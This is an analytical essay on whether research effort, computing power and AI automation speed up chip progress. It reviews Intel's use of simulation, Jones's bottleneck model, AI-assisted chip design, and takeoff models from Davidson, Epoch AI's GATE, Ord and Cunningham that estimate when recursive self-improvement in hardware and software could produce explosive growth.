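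The figures for effort are also doubtful. They cover only the United States, while Japanese research was expanding rapidly in the earlier decade, so worldwide effort may have accelerated less than assumed in the calculation. Many of the newer American firms designed chips without making them, and their research would have done little to bring the next node sooner. Faster progress may also have caused some of the growth in sales by 1995. All three errors would make effort look like a better explanation than it was.

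## Computing power and AI as inputs to chip research

Chip engineers do much of their work on computers, so better computers might speed up progress without any extra staff. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the 2008 post described earlier, Yudkowsky asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology. Unlike the simulated engineers in the same post, these engineers would still think at human speed.

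Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling time of 18 months would become 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. Intel presumably spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories, so a lack of computing power was probably not holding it back. With an 18-month doubling time, computers become about 100 times better in ten years, so the guess implies that doubling the engineers' computing power would bring the next doubling forward by about five days.

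The commenter GenericThinker objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines, at a tiny fraction of its income. Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. Jed added that many slow machines cannot easily replace a few fast ones, because software that divides its work among processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation.

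Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make chip design cycles hundreds of times faster. Jed assumed they would have no effect on the development of new manufacturing processes, because much of that work consists of physical experiments, but called this assumption very conservative. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Jed and Yudkowsky disagreed strongly about chip design but much less about transistor density.

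### Where chip research uses computers

Engineers describe a new chip in code. Design automation software converts the code into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the result to check that it works, a step called verification. Mistakes are very expensive once the design has gone to the factory, so verification takes a lot of effort. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, with verification often accounting for more than half of the spending.

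Simulation also affects how fast a chip runs. The slowest chain of gates, called the critical path, sets the chip's clock speed. More accurate simulations let engineers leave a smaller safety margin, so the clock can run faster.

Many features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so their shapes come out blurred. Manufacturers use software to correct for this by distorting the pattern in advance. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009) report in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* that this correction took 16,000 to 23,000 computing jobs for each complex layer of a chip. Researchers also simulate the physics of new transistors before building them.

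Nallapa and colleagues described Intel only a year after Yudkowsky's question. Design work used 80% of the company's servers, and the design teams had 64,000. Each new chip needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. If computers double in power every two years, the same work on machines ten years older would have needed about two million servers. At an assumed $2,000 each, those servers would have cost about $4 billion, compared with Intel's entire R&D budget of $5.7 billion. Old computers would therefore have burdened Intel much more than Yudkowsky expected.

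Chip designers' demand for computing power has kept growing. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, report that Intel's engineers run more than 308 million design jobs a week. Computing capacity for tape-out, the last stage before a design goes to the factory, grew 631-fold between 2005 and 2024, doubling about every two years, close to the historical pace of Moore's law. Jed had noticed that design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Much of the extra computing power therefore seems to have gone into keeping up with complexity, as did much of the extra research staff.

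Intel's design computing grew 35-fold from 2010 to 2024, but its spending on that computing rose by only a third because computing became much cheaper. At 2010 prices, the computing it used in 2024 would have cost about 26 times as much as Intel paid.

This affects the usual measure of research effort, which divides all R&D spending by wages and so doesn't account for the falling price of computing. If computing made up a tenth of research spending and its price had always fallen this fast, effort would have grown about 9% a year instead of 6.8%, and the return to research, r, would be just under 4 instead of about 5. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, but correcting for cheaper computing clearly lowers the estimate of r.

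The years after 2005 provide a rough test of Jed's claim about fast processors. Single processors stopped getting much faster around then, yet new nodes kept arriving about every two years until 2014. In a later comment, Jed explained that Intel could by then spread familiar simulations efficiently across dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of processors. Simulating a chip in a fundamentally new way would still be harder.

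### Work that computers cannot hurry

A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and engineers then have to wait for test wafers to pass through it. Better computers might cut the time it takes to analyze a batch's defects from a day to an hour, but they would not make the next batch arrive sooner.

Computers can reduce the number of batches, though. Jed described a colleague at Intel who worked out how to use an electron microscope to watch electric charge move through a running chip. The hard part was the software that coordinated the microscope and the chip. The colleague used this tool to find the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody else had been able to diagnose.

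### Why bottlenecks limit the gain

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) explains why a huge improvement in some tasks may speed up research only modestly. (Charles Jones, who devised the law of motion, is a different economist.) Most projects need many tasks, and one slow task slows the whole project. If half the tasks become infinitely fast and the other half do not change, output only doubles. AI may suggest any number of ideas, but somebody still has to test them, so experiments become the bottleneck.

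The calculation is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the slowest tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses it to model a research team with a fixed budget. About a third of R&D spending goes on things other than labour. If all of those became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. If AI could take over only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

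The same model can be applied to Yudkowsky's question. Let s be the share of research spending that goes on computers, and let κ be how many times more productive they become. The rate of progress is then multiplied by

(1 − s · (1 − κ^(−1/2)))^(−2)

With s at 3% and computers 100 times better, progress speeds up by about 6%, and a doubling time of 18 months falls to 17, as Yudkowsky guessed. But with computers 100 times worse, the doubling time rises to 29 months, not 19. Extra computing power helps little once simulation is no longer the bottleneck, while taking computing power away makes it the bottleneck again. So Yudkowsky could have been right about the computers from 2018 even though GenericThinker was right about the ones from 1998.

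I chose the 3% to fit Yudkowsky's guess, and Intel's true share could be quite different.

The strength of the bottlenecks is also uncertain for chips. The harmonic mean matches the median estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study compared research teams that differed in their members, not in their computers.

Automating the researchers' own tasks has a larger effect. In Jones's model, if AI took over a quarter of human research tasks and became infinitely good at everything machines do, progress would be up to 4 times as fast. If it took over nine tenths, progress would be up to 225 times as fast. Chip design is mostly thinking and simulation, so AI could take over a large share of it. Manufacturing research depends much more on experiments, which is a problem for forecasts that assume AI will automate all hardware research.

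### What AI has done for chip design

The best-known recent case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running language models. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that the chip had gone from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". Such a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), a Chinese news report. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, also reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

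The time saved depends on the start date used. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out, which is still very fast but only two to eight months less than usual. OpenAI also had advantages besides AI. Its head of hardware had spent almost nine years working on Google's AI chips, and Broadcom, an experienced chip firm, turned the design into a manufacturable product. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

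AI can also improve the design itself. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its models optimised circuits used in Jalapeño and improved some existing processor designs. Such gains raise a chip's performance even if the schedule stays the same.

Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor automated a much smaller project from start to finish. Their AI agent turned a 219-word description of a simple processor into a factory-ready layout in 12 hours. The processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 they asked for, and perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. *CHIA* (2026) cites a second version of the agent, which designed an accelerator for AI models in 80 hours.

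The 12 hours can't fairly be compared with the 18 to 36 months that a leading-edge chip takes, because this processor is much simpler. Krishna and colleagues expect teams with such agents to finish the most complex designs in three to six months. They also report that the agent sometimes reasoned about circuits as if they were ordinary software, and that it once began a major redesign before looking for a simpler fix. It needed very precise instructions, and they think experienced engineers will still have to guide it.

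Human guidance was also important in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). AI agents wrote and tested the processor code, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. The recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 versions built for a reprogrammable chip and four runs on a physical board. Agents that design chips therefore need computing power to test their designs as well as to run the AI models.

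Such gains are hard to measure, as an older result shows. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google later used the method in three generations of its AI chips, 新智元 reports. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that it did not reliably beat older techniques. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Even if Google's figures are right, the method speeds up only one step of chip design.

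### If design became ten times faster

Suppose a chip takes 24 months from the start of the project to the first deliveries, and design takes 40% of that, or 9.6 months. The 40% is illustrative, not measured. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes about one month. The other 14.4 months do not change, so the whole cycle takes about 15.4 months, or 36% less.

Making design instantaneous would save only one more month, less than speeding up manufacturing and testing by 10% would. The table shows how much shorter the cycle becomes for other shares.

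| Design's share of the cycle | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast | Design instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 60% |

The same limit applies within design. If verification takes half of the design time and AI speeds up only the other half, a tenfold speedup shortens the whole cycle by 18% instead of 36%.

This calculation is stricter than Benjamin Jones's model, in which money saved on one task speeds up the others. A chipmaker can spend its savings on more test wafers, but each wafer still takes as long to pass through the factory.

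### Faster designs and denser transistors

A shorter design cycle does not by itself make transistors smaller. If a new node arrives every three years, designers who work twice as fast can release more chips on each node, but transistor density still improves only when the next node arrives.

Computation per dollar could benefit more, because much of its recent growth came from better designs. If each design builds on the last and improves performance by the same factor, cutting the design cycle from 24 months to 15.4 shortens the doubling time by the same proportion. If most of the improvement comes from new nodes, buyers get each chip 8.6 months sooner, but progress then continues at the old pace. At a two-year doubling time, this is a one-time gain of about a third of a doubling. Even if designs do build on each other, the speedup would fade as the remaining improvements became harder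 to find.

To speed up density gains, computing power has to help manufacturing research, mainly by replacing some test wafers with simulations. This would also make extra staff more useful. In the earlier example of a two-year generation, half of it spent waiting for wafers, λ was about 0.4. If better simulation halved the waiting time, the generation would take 18 months. Doubling the staff would then cut it to 12 months, and λ would be about 0.6.

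## Simulation models that assume a return to hardware research

If AI systems do chip research, better chips let more of them run, which adds to the research effort. Forecasters of AI progress use simulations to estimate how strong this feedback would be. They take the law of motion for technology, fill in exponents estimated from past data, and count AI systems among the researchers. These simulations show how much a forecast depends on λ and r, but they cannot test whether effort drives chip progress, because they assume that λ is above 0.

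### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The best guess was that this step would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, where

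effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson modelled the middle term, hardware, with semi-endogenous growth, the diminishing-productivity hypothesis. According to *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, Davidson estimated r at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, using data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. That is close to the r of about 5 for transistor counts, although the measure of progress is different.

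Hardware plays a fairly small part in the simplest version of the forecast, in which AI systems do no research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. Growth slows to 2.5-fold a year once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to the biggest training run. Software efficiency doubles roughly once a year, so better chips and higher total spending together add about 25% a year. At the average pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Even if all of the 25% came from chips, and doubling the number of chip researchers doubled that contribution, the increase would still take just under seven years.

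The full simulation also lets AI systems gradually take over research on software and hardware. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the step takes about 12 years without this automation and about five with it. When Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median was about three years, but one run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5. The return to hardware research is only one of the uncertain inputs behind this range.

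Davidson acknowledged that the simulation ignored delays, including the time between developing an AI system and deploying it, and adjusted the final forecast by eye to allow for some of them.

### GATE's hardware equation

GATE simulates the whole world economy as AI takes over more of its work. With the symbols used so far, its hardware equation is

(dH/dt)/H = θ · H^(−β) · I^λ · Λ

H is the number of calculations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and I is yearly spending on hardware research. The last factor, Λ, starts at 1 and falls to 0 as chips approach a physical limit.

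By default λ is 0.14 and β is 0.077, so r is about 1.8, far below the 5.2 that Epoch AI started with. The team took a λ of 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish, the software case with the best data, and divided it by 5.2 to get β. They then multiplied λ by 0.35 but left β unchanged, which lowered r. The 0.35 reflects their assumption that doubling a research budget raises research labour by only about 27%.

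This discount is questionable because Bloom and colleagues' r of about 5 already relates progress to spending divided by wages, so it needs no further conversion from money to researchers. Epoch AI justifies the discount by saying that a lower λ gives more conservative results for anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck. Users can also set λ from 0.0625 to 1 and β from 0.01 to 1, which allows an r from 0.06 to 100.

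With the default values, doubling the hardware research budget barely changes the doubling time. Chips initially improve 27.5% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Doubling the budget raises the rate to 30.3% and shortens the doubling time by less than three months. Ignoring the physical limit, the larger budget eventually adds 1.8 doublings.

Unlike Trammell's model, the equation puts no cap on how many researchers can usefully work at once. But with λ at 0.14, a millionfold increase in the budget would make chips improve only about seven times as fast, so a low λ has much the same effect as a cap.

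### Physical limits and new factories in GATE

Epoch AI based the physical limit on energy. It estimated the most calculations a conventional chip could ever perform per unit of energy, assumed that electricity would become ten times cheaper, and spread the cost of a chip over ten years. The resulting limit is 100,000 times today's calculations per dollar, give or take a factor of 100. This may be too high, because the energy estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic while today's figure is based on a chip's speed at 16 bits. Using 16 bits for both would lower the limit to about 6,000 times today's level.

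This limit slows progress long before chips reach it. Λ is proportional to the number of tenfold improvements still available, so the first one lowers it from 1 to 0.8. With the default exponents, maintaining the same rate of progress after a tenfold improvement would take 3.5 times the research budget without the limit and about 17 times with it. Under the historical estimate for chips, with r at 5, doing so would take only 1.6 times as many researchers.

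GATE treats the time needed to build factories as an extra cost. Epoch AI cites a survey of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, in which the time from the start of construction to production averaged 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. In the model, a buyer in a hurry can always get chips sooner by paying more. If x is the amount of new computing capacity added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, the average price is the normal price multiplied by

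((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

Under GATE's formula, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times. This looks too steep for AI chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that their total computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. For that growth, the formula gives a price of about 20 times normal. One reason the real cost is lower may be that AI chips can take over factory capacity that used to make other chips.

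A better chip design also takes time to spread, because it helps only the chips made afterwards, whereas a software improvement immediately helps every computer that runs it. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock of chips wears out each year, so with steady purchases it takes a little over two years to replace half of it.

The final limit in GATE, which concerns heat, caps the total number of calculations at what computers could do with 1% of the energy the Earth radiates each year. That is roughly ten billion times the capacity in use for AI at the start of 2025, so the cap does not affect the early years of a simulation.

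### When chips supply the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all chip research, and run on a fixed number of chips. If chips become twice as good, the same number can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to chip performance A, and the law of motion becomes

(dA/dt)/A = g₀ · A^(λ−β)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1. As with Solomonoff's community of artificial scientists, growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. One doubling of chip performance doubles the researchers, who eventually produce r more doublings, so each round of improvement pays for a larger one. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth slows down.

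Both r = 5, the baseline estimate for the chip industry, and r = 2.6, the estimate for Intel alone, are well above 1. With r above 1, the equation reaches infinity, called a singularity, after

1 / (g₀ · λ · (1 − 1/r)) years

With g₀ at 35% and λ at 1, the singularity arrives after 3.6 years if r is 5 and after 4.6 years if r is 2.6. The first four doublings take 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 years when r is 5, and 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 years when r is 2.6. Halving r delays the singularity by only about a year, while halving λ with r unchanged doubles the time until it arrives.

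The model can include a delay by assuming that new chips reach the AI researchers only every two years, when new factories open, and that the number of researchers stays constant in between. The table shows results with and without the delay. Without help from AI, the old 35% trend would make chips 16 times better in eight years.

| λ | r | Years to singularity, no delay | Improvement after eight years, two-year delay |
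|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 67,000-fold |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 190-fold |
| 0.4 | 5 | 8.9 | 62-fold |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 34-fold |
| 0.2 | 5 | 17.9 | 28-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 23-fold |

With the delay, chips become only 5.6 times better in the first four years even in the most favourable case, compared with four times better on the old trend. Most of the gain comes in the last two years. If λ is 0.2, as the average of published estimates suggests, chips after eight years are less than twice as good as they would have been on the old trend.

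The two-year delay suits manufacturing research better than design research, because existing factories can make improved designs. The calculation also generously assumes that AI systems can replace every part of the research, including the experiments.

GATE's default values would not produce a runaway of this kind. Its equation measures research effort in dollars instead of researchers, so better chips help chip research only by growing the economy, which pays for larger research budgets. Even if those budgets grew in full proportion to chip performance, progress would not accelerate, because the physical limit adds about 0.087 to β at the start, bringing it to 0.164, above the λ of 0.14. Without the 0.35 discount, λ would be its original 0.4 and progress would accelerate until chips were within a factor of about 22 of the limit, so the discount alone determines whether GATE's hardware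 equation allows a runaway.

### A network of research sectors

Davidson's later model, presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives each field of research its own equation for progress and connects the fields in a network, so that progress in one raises research productivity in others. Better chips, for example, let more AI researchers work on software, and better software lets the same chips run more researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

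Cunningham and colleagues give the exact condition for explosive growth. It depends on a table of how much a 1% improvement in each technology would speed up progress in each of the others and in itself. Growth is explosive if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This number measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself.

For a network of only software and hardware, with constant spending on computers, the condition reduces to

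(share of software research automated × software r) + (share of hardware research automated × hardware r) > 1

This version assumes that the automated share measures how much total research effort rises as AI labour increases. If AI takes over all hardware research and no software research, this version reduces to the condition that r for hardware is above 1.

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

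The two-technology condition gives an idea of how much hardware could contribute to such a result. With 5% of hardware research automated, hardware adds 0.25 to the total if its r is 5, and 0.13 if its r is 2.6. If software's r is 1.25, the figure GATE uses, software exceeds the threshold on its own. If software's r is 0.83, the maximum likelihood estimate for chess, the total is 1.08 with the higher hardware estimate, which exceeds the threshold, and 0.96 with the lower one, which does not. Hardware can therefore push the total over the threshold when software falls slightly short, even though people still do nearly all the chip research.

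Hardware's contribution would grow quickly with further automation. At an r of 5, automating just over 20% of hardware research would be enough for explosive growth, even without progress in software. Reaching this threshold doesn't determine how long the acceleration takes, which again depends heavily on λ.

### Ord's objection: each round takes time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects to the type of equation behind these results because it treats improvement as continuous, so that a slightly better system immediately makes research slightly faster. In reality, people or AI systems have to finish each improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

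If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so performance cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains per round. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers running on their own chips. Rounds that shorten more slowly may not fit, since the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

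Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for a round, and hardware has some of the longest rounds. Improving the software around an AI model may take seconds and improving its training may take months, but developing a successor to today's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines could take decades. Ord expects that growth would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

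This objection to the singularity is sound, but it is weaker against the forecast of rapid acceleration. The two-year delay in the table rules out infinite growth, yet chips still improve 67,000-fold in eight years if λ is 1 and r is 5. Ord, like Sandberg, accepts that such equations may still fit well for part of the way to the singularity. The six-year figure in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues is best read as an estimate of when their equations would stop applying.

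Davidson and colleagues also address the objection that a few tasks AI cannot do would hold up all the rest. They find that their result still holds if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. For chips, this means automating both design and the slow experimental work in manufacturing.

### The missing hardware sector

Cunningham and colleagues built several related models in September 2026 to judge whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. Their main calculation covers only improvements in algorithms and holds computing power fixed. They leave a model with separate software, hardware and data sectors to future work.

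Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Scores rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the benefit per point is rising.

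Including hardware research could greatly lower the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues put r for algorithms at about 1. In their model, better algorithms and more computing power raise AI capability in the same way, so better chips bought with the same budget should count too. If AI helped chip research as much as it helps AI research, the threshold would fall to 2.6% with an r for chips of 5, or 4.3% with an r of 2.6. Both are well below the estimated 9%. But if AI helped chip research only a tenth as much, the thresholds would be 10% and 12%, just above the estimate.
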